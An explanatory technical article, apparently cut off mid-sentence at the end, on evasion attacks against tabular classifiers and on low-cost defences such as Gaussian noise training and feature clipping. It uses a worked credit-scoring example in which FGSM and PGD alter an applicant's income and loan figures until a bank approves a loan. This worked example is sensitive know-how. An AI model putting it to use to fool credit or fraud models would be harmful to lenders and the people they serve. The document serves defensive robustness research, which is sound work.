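# Gaussian noise training and feature-bound clipping as low-cost defences for tabular models against evasion attacks

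## Tabular models, evasion attacks and the cost of adversarial training

A tabular classifier is a trained model that assigns a class, such as "will repay" or "fraudulent", to one row of a table. The row might describe a loan application, a card payment or a network connection, and each column, or feature, holds one attribute. Logistic regression, boosted decision trees (sums of many small trees of yes/no questions) and neural networks can all serve as tabular classifiers. Because the predicted class affects who gets money or access, some people have a reason to change the row before it reaches the model. An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

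Most of what researchers know about evasion attacks comes from work on images. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports over 10,000 publications on adversarial examples since 2014. A systematic search in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) found 53 papers that introduce or apply attacks on tabular models, excluding work mainly about defences. Researchers studying tabular models borrowed their attacks, limits on the attacker and standard defence from image research, and some of these suit tabular data poorly.

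### A credit model with four features

The following example uses invented numbers. A bank scores loan applicants on four features. It scales each feature to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the feature's lowest value in the bank's data and dividing by the feature's range.

| Feature | Range in the data | Applicant | Scaled value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €0 to €100,000 | €50,000 | 0.5 | +2 |
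| Loan amount | €0 to €50,000 | €20,000 | 0.4 | −2 |
| Late payments | 0 to 10 | 3 | 0.3 | −4 |
| Credit history | 0 to 20 years | 8 years | 0.4 | +1 |

The score s is the sum of each scaled value times its weight, which mathematicians write as w·x:

s = 2(0.5) − 2(0.4) − 4(0.3) + 1(0.4) = −0.6

The bank lends when the score s is above zero, which means an estimated probability of repayment above 50% under the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). This applicant's probability is 35%, so the bank refuses. Suppose the refusal is correct because the applicant would default. An attacker then wants to raise the score above zero by changing the row as little as possible.

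The type of a feature determines which changes to it make sense. Income and loan amount are numeric and can take almost any value. Late payments come in whole numbers, and since one late payment equals 0.1 on the scaled axis, a scaled value of 0.26 is impossible. A categorical feature such as housing status (owner, tenant, mortgage holder) has no natural numeric value, so engineers usually use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. An attack that treats these columns as ordinary numbers can produce a person who is 0.9 owner and 0.1 tenant. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from phishing detection, in which a yes-or-no column records whether a web page opens the visitor's mail program and an attack sets it to 0.5, a value no real page can have.

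Attack software therefore repairs rows. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that rounds integer features to whole numbers and, within each one-hot block, sets the highest entry to 1 and the others to 0.

An attacker cannot change some features. A borrower can misstate income or ask for a smaller loan, but a credit bureau keeps the record of late payments and the length of the credit history. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a set of robustness tests on financial data, represents this with a mask of ones and zeros. The mask multiplies every step of the attack, so immutable features, marked with zeros, never change. In the example the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0). Valid rows may also have to obey relations between features, such as the formula that sets the instalment from the loan amount, interest rate and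 term.

The size of the change that a limit allows an attacker to make depends on how the features are scaled. In the bank's data, a change of 0.1 is €10,000 of income, €5,000 of loan, one late payment or two years of history. If the data had included a single applicant with an income of €1 million, the same 0.1 would be €100,000 of income. Many engineers standardise instead, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of €20,000, a change of 0.1 is €2,000. Zeng and colleagues standardise the numeric columns of their datasets and let the attacker move processed features by up to 0.1, which they call a stress test rather than a full model of attack costs. Two papers that both report a limit of 0.1 may allow changes that differ tenfold or more in euros.

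### Budgets and norms

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make, in a stated norm on scaled features. Let x be the row, y its true class and f the classifier. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and, in a table, such that x + δ is still a valid row. Two norms dominate. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, so an L∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move all four features by 0.1 at once. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and under it the features share one budget.

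For a linear score, the most damage each budget permits is easy to calculate. Under L∞, the attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the score and gains ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε‖w‖₁, which is 9ε in the example. Under L2, the attacker gains most by moving along the weight vector. The gain is ε times the vector's length, ε‖w‖₂, which is 5ε because √(4 + 4 + 16 + 1) = 5. With ε = 0.1, the L∞ attacker raises the score from −0.6 to +0.3 and gets the loan, while the L2 attacker reaches only −0.1. An L∞ attacker restricted by the mask to income and loan amount gains 4ε and reaches only −0.2.

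The gap between the norms widens with the number of columns. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that many small changes add up to a large one: if a linear model has n features and an average absolute weight of m, an L∞ attacker with budget ε gains εmn. The Lending Club loan data in *FraudBench* have 188 columns after processing, so an average weight of 0.1 and a budget of 0.1 give a gain of 1.88, three times what the applicant above needs. That figure overstates the threat somewhat, since an attacker cannot change every one-hot column freely and still have a valid row.

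These norms also fit one-hot columns poorly. An actual switch from tenant to owner changes two entries by 1 each, a distance of 1 in L∞ and about 1.41 in L2. Under an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attack can lower the active entry to 0.9 and raise another to 0.1, but the repair step then restores the original category. No L∞ budget below 0.5 can switch a category this way. Zeng and colleagues use this repair with a budget of 0.1, so the attack cannot change those categories in two of their datasets.

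Image researchers chose norms because a small distance between two pictures usually means that a person sees the same thing in both. A small distance between two rows of a table does not guarantee that they mean the same thing. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one feature differs, but a lender would now be right to refuse. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) replaces the norm with a limit on what the attacker can afford. Nearly every published comparison of defences still uses norm budgets.

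### Finding the worst change

With a linear model the attacker can read the best direction off the weights. For other models Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as a model with parameters θ does worse on row x with true class y. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how quickly the loss rises with each feature. FGSM keeps only the signs and spends the whole budget in one step:

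x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For the applicant who would default, the usual logistic loss is log(1 + eˢ). Its gradient at s = −0.6 is 0.354 times the weights (2, −2, −4, 1), so the signs are (+, −, −, +). With ε = 0.1, the new row is (0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5), which means an income of €60,000, a loan of €15,000, two late payments and ten years of history. The score rises to 0.3 and the estimated probability of repayment rises from 35% to 57%, so the bank approves the loan.

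On a linear model, the fast gradient sign method makes the most damaging change possible within the L∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

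xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The operator Π returns the row to the permitted set. Under an L∞ budget, it moves any feature that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. With α = 0.04, the first step takes the applicant to (0.54, 0.36, 0.26, 0.44) and a score of −0.24. The second step raises the score to +0.12, which is already enough to get the loan. A third step would put each feature 0.12 from its original value, but Π reduces this to 0.1. The attack ends on the same row that FGSM found because the gradient never changes sign. After the first step the row contains 2.6 late payments, so an attacker who stops early has to round to a whole number.

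Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main evidence that PGD is a good approximation of the worst case. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from images, where every point in the permitted set is a valid input.

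### What the attacker knows

Both formulas require the gradient, so they describe a white-box attacker, who has the model's architecture and parameters. A transfer attacker, who lacks these, trains a substitute model on similar data, finds a row that fools it and hopes the same row also fools the target. A query-only attacker sends rows to the target and observes its outputs, which may be scores or only predicted labels. The taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) also has separate headings for white-box attacks, black-box attacks (those without access to the model's internals) and transfer.

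Keeping the credit model secret does little to protect it, because FGSM uses only the signs of the four weights, and almost any substitute trained on loan data would raise the score for income and lower it for late payments. If the bank returns scores, an attacker can recover all four signs with five queries: one for the original row, then one for each feature after a small change. If the bank returns only "yes" or "no", the attacker has to search along the boundary between the two, which takes many more queries. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) proposes a decision-based attack of this kind for rows that mix numbers and categories. Boosted trees have no useful gradient, so Zeng and colleagues test them with two query-only methods, Square Attack and HopSkipJump.

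White-box access is still the stricter test. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues' hardened classifier kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and more than 64% against weaker black-box and transfer attacks.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. Since a better attack may succeed on more inputs, this figure is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker. The bound can be very loose. Simonetto and colleagues attacked a neural network on Lending Club data, with an L2 budget of 0.5, using an earlier form of PGD that penalises invalid rows. The attack left accuracy unchanged at 68.3%. When they added step sizes that adapt to the attack's progress, a repair after each step and a second, random starting point, accuracy fell to 0.2%.

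Papers also differ in what they count. Simonetto and colleagues attack only correctly classified rows from the class where errors are harmful, such as bad loans or phishing pages, and count an invalid adversarial row as a failed attack. Accuracy is nearly meaningless when fraud is rare. In one card-payment dataset of *FraudBench*, only 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, so a model that approves everything is 99.83% accurate. Zeng and colleagues therefore report the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model ranks the few frauds above the many honest payments.

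### Adversarial training and its price

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on the rows as they are. Adversarial training asks for a small loss on the worst row within the budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here E is the average over rows and their true classes. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause within the budget, and the defender trains the model to minimise the average of that loss. In the credit example, with ε = 0.1, the applicant who would default contributes a loss of 0.85, measured at the attacked row, instead of the 0.44 that ordinary training would use. A small value of the objective guarantees that the average loss is low under every attack within the budget, whatever its method. In practice the defender only approximates the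 inner maximum, so the guarantee depends on how close the approximation is.

For a linear model, the search is unnecessary because the worst case moves the score by exactly ε‖w‖₁ against the true class. The trainer can add that term to the loss with almost no extra computation. A neural network has no such formula, so the trainer has to run PGD on each batch of rows again at every update, because the worst-case rows can change when the parameters do.

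This is where the cost arises, and Xu, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training*, set out the count. An ordinary training iteration makes one forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute its gradient with respect to the parameters. A PGD step needs the gradient with respect to the input, and this too takes a full forward and backward pass. With K attack steps before each update,

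cost of one adversarial iteration ≈ (K + 1) × cost of one ordinary iteration

Adversarial training with seven PGD steps, a usual choice for CIFAR-10, takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and with ten steps it takes eleven times as much. *Fast is better than free* (2020) gives the factor as K, the number of steps, because it counts only the attack's gradients. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes and training with seven PGD steps took 5,418 minutes, a factor of 6.9. The finished model runs at the same speed as any other, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes.

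The same paper also weakens the case for alternatives to adversarial training by making that training faster. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that one backward pass can compute the gradients for both the parameters and the input. They train on each batch several times in a row, updating the model and the perturbation together, and reduce the number of passes through the data proportionally. With eight repeats per batch, training took 785 minutes and the model kept 46.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for the slower standard method. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses this method for image models, and *DeepTrust* (2025) adapts it to the binary features used in Android malware detection.

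Many tabular networks are small, and a bank whose model trains in five minutes can probably accept forty for adversarial training. But adversarial training can still be difficult or slow on tabular data, because each attack step may need a repair to keep the row valid, boosted trees have no gradient for PGD to follow, and the more thorough searches take a long time. Simonetto and colleagues found their gradient attack 75 times faster than MOEVA, an evolutionary search that succeeds more often. Using MOEVA in adversarial training would mean running the slower search at every update. Choosing ε and K by trial and error multiplies the training time again. A defence that needs less computation would therefore be useful, though the saving is likely to matter less than it does for large image models.

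Gaussian noise regularisation adds random normal noise to the features of each training row. It doesn't search for the worst-case perturbation, so it takes about as much computation as ordinary training. Feature-bounded projection, or clipping, replaces any feature value outside its allowed range with the nearest end of that range before the row reaches the model, which is left unchanged.

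## How training with Gaussian noise changes a model

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst row within a budget. Gaussian noise regularisation minimises the average loss over random nearby rows:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x + ξ, y) ], with each ξⱼ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here ξ is a list of independent random numbers, one per feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. E is the average over the training rows and the noise. About a third of the draws are larger than σ in absolute value, so σ is not a limit in the way ε is.

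The usual algorithm is short:

1. Scale the features and choose σ.
2. Take a batch of training rows.
3. Draw a new random number for every entry in the batch and add it.
4. Compute the loss on the noisy rows with their original labels, and update the parameters.
5. Repeat with the next batch and new noise.
6. After training, score incoming rows without noise.

For the refused loan applicant in the four-feature credit model, with σ = 0.1, one noise draw might be (+0.05, −0.12, +0.03, −0.08). The noisy row has an income of €55,000, a loan of €14,000, 3.3 late payments and 6.4 years of credit history. Its score is −0.46 instead of −0.6, and its label is still "would default". Over many draws, the score varies around −0.6 with a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂ = 0.5.

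### Four procedures with similar names

Papers use similar names for procedures that differ in their effect and in the computation they need. The algorithm above draws fresh noise for every batch, so training for 100 passes through the data uses 100 different versions of each row. The noise also makes the updates more erratic, which Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) name as a drawback in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, because the trainer must present samples many more times to average over the noise.

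A trainer can instead make the noisy copies once and store them with the original rows. In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) made ten copies of each training image. One pass through the enlarged data then takes about eleven times as long. Because the copies never change, a flexible model can also memorise them.

An output-difference penalty keeps the ordinary loss on the clean row and adds a term for how far noise moves the output:

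L(θ, x, y) + λ‖h(x + ξ) − h(x)‖₂

The function h gives the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for image classifiers. Computing the penalty takes two forward passes per row. The penalty ignores the label, so it penalises a change in the scores equally whether the change corrects a prediction or makes it wrong.

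Noise at prediction time makes the decision random. If the bank adds noise with σ = 0.1 to each application before scoring it, the refused applicant has an 11.5% chance of approval without changing anything. Submitting the same form six times would give a 52% chance of at least one approval.

Randomised smoothing reduces that randomness by taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input. About 88% of this applicant's copies lead to a refusal, so the vote is almost certain to refuse. The vote also has a provable radius of stability, which the next section derives. People confuse noise training with randomised smoothing because engineers usually train the voting model on noisy rows too, so that it classifies noisy copies well. A bank that trains with noise but scores each clean row only once does not get the stability guarantee.

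### Linear regression

In linear regression the effect of noise has an exact formula. Let r = y − w·x be the error on a clean row. On the noisy row the squared error is

(r − w·ξ)² = r² − 2r(w·ξ) + (w·ξ)²

The middle term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. In the last term, products of noise on different features also average to zero, which leaves σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Therefore

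E[(y − w·(x + ξ))²] = (y − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖₂²

This is ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks weights by penalising their squares, with σ² as the strength of the penalty. The equation holds for any σ, however large, and for any independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², so the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. For linear regression, adding the penalty directly therefore has the same effect as training with noise.

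An L∞ attacker with budget ε moves the prediction by up to ε‖w‖₁, always in the direction that increases the error. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the resulting loss:

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁²

An L∞ attack on a linear regression can add ε‖w‖₁ to the absolute error |r| before it is squared. Suppose a regression had the credit model's weights and an error of 0.5 on some row, giving a clean squared error of 0.25. Noise with σ = 0.1 would raise the expected squared error to 0.50, while an L∞ attack with ε = 0.1 would raise the squared error to (0.5 + 0.9)² = 1.96. Because of the cross term 2ε|r|‖w‖₁, the attack also adds more to the squared error on rows with large errors, whereas noise adds the same expected amount to every row.

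Correlated columns show why the choice of norm matters. Suppose the bank stores income in two identical columns whose weights sum to 2. The squared L2 norm is 4 if all the weight is on one column and 2 if each has a weight of 1, so noise training favours the even split. Splitting the weight halves the noise penalty but leaves the L1 norm at 2, so an L∞ attacker who can change both columns gains as much as before.

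Ribeiro and colleagues compared the fitted weights on a table of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. Training against L∞ attacks gave nearly the same weights as the lasso, which penalises the L1 norm and sets many weights to exactly zero. Training against L2 attacks resembled ridge regression, except that a large enough budget drove all the weights to zero. For linear regression, noise training is therefore related to adversarial training against L2 attacks. Most tabular evaluations that use an L∞ budget test it against attacks that correspond to a different penalty.

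### Smooth losses and Bishop's result

Logistic regression and neural networks have no such exact formula. For small noise, a second-order Taylor expansion gives an approximation:

L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + ξ·∇ₓL + ½ ξᵀHξ

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the features. Averaging over the noise removes the gradient term and leaves

E[L(x + ξ)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) tr(H)

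where tr(H), the trace, adds up each feature's own second derivative. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) derives this form for a general loss. The gradient term disappears only because the noise averages to zero. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) makes the same expansion for noise that randomly masks pixels, and there a gradient term remains.

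For the logistic loss, tr(H) equals p(1 − p)‖w‖₂², where p is the estimated probability. The applicant has p = 0.354, so the added term is 0.005 × 0.229 × 25, or about 0.03. This raises the loss from 0.44 to 0.47, compared with 0.85 under adversarial training with ε = 0.1. The effect of noise grows with σ², while the effect of an attack grows roughly with ε, so small noise penalises the model much less than an equally small attack.

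Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, took the argument further for neural networks. With f as the network's output and squared error as the loss, the added term has two parts:

σ²( ‖∇ₓf‖² + (f − y)Δf )

Δf is the sum of the output's second derivatives. The second part can be negative, which makes it unsuitable as a training penalty, but Bishop showed that it can be dropped. The best model predicts the average outcome for each input, so at the minimum the errors f − y average to zero (up to a term of order σ²), and only the squared gradient remains. Noise training therefore favours a model whose output changes slowly around the training rows. Penalties that favour smooth functions in this way are called Tikhonov regularisation.

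Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, reach the same penalty by assuming that the model fits every training point exactly. Bishop's argument needs only the average error to vanish, and this suits credit data better, since two applicants with identical rows can have different outcomes. (Both papers print the second part with a stray factor of ½. It makes no difference, because that part drops out.)

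For cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use, Bishop's penalty is (σ²/2)‖∇ₓp‖² / (p(1 − p)). In logistic regression this reduces to the term in the credit example.

The derivation assumes small noise, plenty of data, a flexible model and the same noise variance on every input. The small-noise assumption can fail badly. Multiplying the four credit weights by 10 makes the score −6, so the model predicts default with near certainty. The loss is nearly flat there, so the formula gives an expected loss of 0.03. But the noise now moves the score with a standard deviation of 5 and carries it above zero in 11.5% of draws, so the true expected loss is about 0.35. Training on randomly drawn noise accounts for this risk, which a penalty computed only at the clean row misses.

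Reed and colleagues describe the effect of noise without assuming that σ is small. The model effectively fits a blurred target, where the value at each point is a weighted average of the outcomes around it.

### The 2017 Gaussian augmentation defence

Zantedeschi and colleagues adapted noise training to defend against evasion attacks. They combined it with a bounded activation, which caps the output of each unit in the network, here at 1. They argued that adversarial training strengthens a model in only a few directions, usually one per input, while random noise covers many. They also expected Gaussian noise to make the model's confidence fall gradually with distance from each training point.

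One experiment tested Gaussian noise training on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using ten noisy copies per image and σ = 0.3 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The attack applied FGSM in small increments and stopped once the prediction changed. Under attack, accuracy was 52.07% for an undefended network, 56.44% for one trained on FGSM examples, and 73.96% for one trained with Gaussian noise. The average change needed to fool the network, relative to the size of the image, rose from 0.202 without a defence to 0.440 with noise training.

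The 73.96% accuracy came from training with noise and an ordinary activation. Adding the bounded activation lowered accuracy to 69.56%, although the attacker then needed a slightly larger change, 0.471. The average length of the loss gradient fell from 0.061 to 0.024 with noise alone, as Bishop's result would predict, but rose to 0.075 when the bounded activation was added.

The results on CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.05, were weaker. Training with noise raised accuracy from 51.55% to 59.96% against FGSM examples transferred from another network. Against transferred examples from DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, accuracy was 76.80% with noise training and 77.76% without it. None of these attacks was PGD, and researchers later broke the defence with stronger attacks.

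The defence can also take more computation than the claim of "practically no cost" suggests. Drawing random numbers takes little, but training on ten extra copies of each image takes more per pass through the data than adversarial training with seven PGD steps. The total stays close to that of ordinary training only if fresh noise is added to each batch instead, or if training uses far fewer passes.

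### Avoiding the sampling

Since noise acts approximately as a gradient penalty, a trainer can compute the penalty directly instead of adding noise. Bishop proposed this as a practical alternative, and in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995) he recommended explicit regularisation for most applications. *Adversarial Boot Camp* (2020) uses a gradient penalty to produce a network that behaves as if it had noise in its inputs, as a starting point for certified smoothing. Each update requires differentiating a gradient, which takes extra computation but no noisy copies of the data. The equivalence between the penalty and noise also assumes that the noise is small.

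Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, calculate the network's average output under noise instead. Their method relies on an exact formula for a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If the unit's input has mean μ and standard deviation s, its average output is

μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a unit computes the credit score, so that μ = −0.6 and s = 0.5. Its output on the clean row is 0, and its average output over noisy copies is 0.028. The method passes these averages through the rest of the network in one extra forward pass, treating the later layers as approximately linear, and adds the loss of the resulting prediction to the ordinary loss.

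At similar clean accuracy, the method matched 21-fold noisy augmentation on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was about twice as robust as the best augmented network. But Alfadly and colleagues measured robustness as the share of predictions that survive random noise, and they ran no evasion attack. Their penalty also uses the loss of the average output, while noise training uses the average of the losses. In a linear model the average output equals the clean output, so the method would add no penalty on the weights and cannot replace ridge regression.

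In *May the Noise be with you*, Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023) inject noise after the first linear operation and approximate each layer's output by a normal distribution, tracking its variance as well as its mean. They train the network to raise the probability that the true class scores highest, and add no noise when making predictions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained with more noise were more accurate under PGD attacks. Clean accuracy fell as σ rose in their MNIST plot, although they conclude that the method does not reduce it. They also say the method may need more computation than ordinary training.

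### Random and adversarial penalties compared

Dai and colleagues directly compared random and worst-case versions of the same penalty. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and added a penalty on the difference between the model's outputs for two inputs. The second input was a noisy copy (σ = 0.2) in the random version and the result of a one-step search for the largest change in output in the worst-case version. They then tested each model on twelve attacks, eleven of which were not used in training, including small spatial distortions, colour shifts and artificial snow.

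| PGD training attack | Added penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the training attack | Average over 12 attacks | Share of images that survive all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | none | 91.1% | 70.0% | 44.3% | 0.1% |
| L2 | random | 86.9% | 68.2% | 49.3% | 4.2% |
| L2 | adversarial | 89.6% | 70.3% | 48.9% | 5.9% |
| L∞ | none | 85.5% | 51.0% | 48.7% | 1.3% |
| L∞ | random | 80.7% | 46.1% | 52.1% | 6.3% |
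| L∞ | adversarial | 83.2% | 51.5% | 50.0% | 5.5% |

The random penalty did as well as the adversarial one against unfamiliar attacks, or slightly better on average. It reduced clean accuracy more, and it weakened the model against the attack used in training, by about five percentage points in the L∞ case. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on a new attack, random penalties often reduced the share of images classified correctly under both attacks, while the adversarial penalty usually increased it. Every model in the table had also undergone adversarial training, so the results support adding noise to adversarial training but don't show whether noise could replace it.

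Noise with the same strength in every direction may not be the best random noise for training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) optimises the distribution of the perturbations and reports larger gains than with fixed random noise. The optimal distribution is not Gaussian and varies by direction. Tabular data has more basic reasons for treating directions differently.

### What goes wrong on tables

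Unlike image pixels, the columns of a table usually differ in scale and type. Noise with a single σ therefore changes some columns much more than others, and the size of each change depends on how the bank scales its data. Multiplicative noise avoids this dependence by replacing each value x with x(1 + κZ), where Z is a standard normal draw and κ sets the strength. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 and found that κ of about 0.2 improved the clean accuracy of a small network, while stronger noise reduced it. On a table, however, multiplicative noise never changes a zero, so an applicant with no late payments would still have none in every noisy copy.

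Gaussian noise turns a one-hot entry for housing status from (1, 0, 0) into something like (1.07, −0.12, 0.04), which matches no valid category. With σ = 0.1, the noise practically never makes another category the largest entry, so the model is not trained on the change a real attacker would make, which is to claim a different category. The noise still applies the full ridge penalty to the weights on those columns.

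That penalty falls hardest on rare categories. In a linear regression with an intercept and uncorrelated columns, noise training keeps a share v/(v + σ²) of each weight, where v is the variance of the column. A category present in a share q of the rows has v = q(1 − q). With σ = 0.1:

| Column | Variance | Share of the weight kept |
|---|---|---|
| Category present in 50% of rows | 0.25 | 96% |
| Income (standard deviation €20,000) | 0.04 | 80% |
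| Category present in 1% of rows | 0.0099 | 50% |
| Category present in 0.1% of rows | 0.0010 | 9% |

A noise level that barely affects the weight on a common category shrinks the weight on a rare one almost to zero, even though a rare category can be valuable evidence, such as a payment type that fraudsters favour. Standardising every column to a variance of 1 avoids this, because noise with σ = 0.1 then leaves 99% of each weight. Noise can also obscure rare classes. Where frauds lie close to honest payments and honest payments outnumber them by nearly 600 to 1, as in one of the *FraudBench* datasets, noisy copies of honest rows can obscure the few frauds.

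Integer columns suffer from the blurring that Reed and colleagues describe. Suppose that 80% of applicants with up to two late payments repay, and 20% of those with three or more. If all counts from 0 to 10 are equally common, adding noise with a standard deviation of one late payment changes the best prediction to about 62% at two late payments and 38% at three, which removes most of the real difference between them. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.3 leaves predictions at whole numbers almost unchanged, but the noise then mostly affects predictions at values such as 2.4, which never occur.

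Noise also breaks relations between columns. If it changes the loan amount and the instalment independently, the noisy row no longer satisfies the formula that links them. Jacobsen and colleagues study this problem for data that lie on a known curved surface, and show that noise along the surface penalises only the part of the gradient along it. Ordinary noise also flattens the model in directions in which valid rows never vary. For a bank that rejects inconsistent applications, this extra smoothing reduces accuracy to protect against rows the bank would never score. A bank without such checks may still benefit from it.

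A decision tree's output is constant within each region and jumps at the thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient penalty has nothing to reduce. Noisy copies can still change a tree by altering which rows fall on each side of a threshold. For example, if a tree splits late payments at 2.5 and σ is one payment, about 31% of the copies of a row with three late payments fall below the threshold. This changes the averages in the leaves and may move the threshold. In a one-hot column split at 0.5, noise with σ = 0.1 almost never moves a value across the threshold, but it turns two distinct values into thousands, which gives the training algorithm many meaningless places to split.

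Stability under random noise is also poor evidence that a tree model can resist an attacker. In *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest (an average of many trees) scored 0% on the paper's measure of failures under small Gaussian noise in network data. But the random forest, like every other model trained without additional generated rows, failed completely on adversarial rows.

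### Setting the noise level for each feature

Giving each feature its own noise level σⱼ reduces most of these problems. The linear regression penalty is then Σσⱼ²wⱼ², so the person training the model can choose how strongly to discourage reliance on each column. *Wasserstein Diffusion Tikhonov Regularization* (2019) derives the corresponding weighted gradient penalty for networks, and the formula of Alfadly and colleagues allows a separate variance for each input, but both papers deal with images. The following procedure for tables comes from the formulas above and has not been tested enough in experiments to recommend it with confidence.

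For a numeric feature, choose a plausible change in the original units and divide it by the feature's range, or by its standard deviation if the data are standardised. Give features that the attacker cannot change little or no noise. With invented values for the bank:

| Feature | Can the attacker change it? | Plausible change | σⱼ on the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Yes | €5,000 | 0.05 |
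| Loan amount | Yes | €2,000 | 0.04 |
| Late payments | No | None | 0 |
| Credit history | No | None | 0 |

If every feature has the same σ, the credit model's penalty is proportional to 4 + 4 + 16 + 1, and late payments and credit history account for 17 of the 25. Uniform noise would therefore make the model rely less on the two features that an applicant cannot fake. With the noise levels in the table, the penalty applies only to income and loan amount, so training shifts weight towards the credit bureau's records. A little noise on those records may still be worthwhile if they contain errors or the model overfits.

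Categorical features need random replacement. With a small probability q, the trainer replaces the category with one drawn from the column's observed frequencies, changing the whole one-hot block together so that every noisy row contains a real category. For a single categorical column, this moves the best prediction for each category a fraction q of the way towards the overall average, however rare the category is. With q = 5%, a category present in 0.1% of rows keeps 95% of its effect, compared with 9% under Gaussian noise of 0.1. Similarly, the trainer can occasionally change integer features by one unit. The trainer should recompute derived columns, such as the instalment, after adding noise to the columns they depend on. Clipping the noisy copies to the allowed range keeps them plausible, but shifts the average of the noise near the ends of that range.

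The trainer also has to choose how strong the noise should be overall. They can multiply all the σⱼ by a common factor, which keeps their ratios fixed, and try several factors, such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Clean validation accuracy alone is a poor guide because it would tend to favour weak noise. In the experiments of Alfadly and colleagues, models trained with more noise were generally less accurate on clean data but more stable under noise. Arous and colleagues learned σ together with the weights, and on MNIST it fell from 1.9 to 0.7, but the training minimised their own loss and involved no attacker. A bank could set a limit on how much clean performance it is willing to lose, then pick the setting within that limit that has the highest robust accuracy against the strongest attack it can run on valid rows.

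## How much protection random noise gives against a worst-case change

Measuring how often random noise changes a model's decision is much easier than finding the worst change an attacker could make. On a linear model, the error rate under noise gives the exact distance from a row to the decision boundary, the set of rows where the score is zero. On other models, the error rate is a less exact guide to that distance. In a table with many columns, a small attack can still change the model's decision on a row where random noise almost never does.

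### From an error rate to a distance

Take a linear score s and a row that the model classifies correctly. Its L2 distance from the boundary is m = |s|/‖w‖₂. Gaussian noise changes the score by w·ξ, which has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The model makes an error when the noise carries the score past zero, so the error rate is

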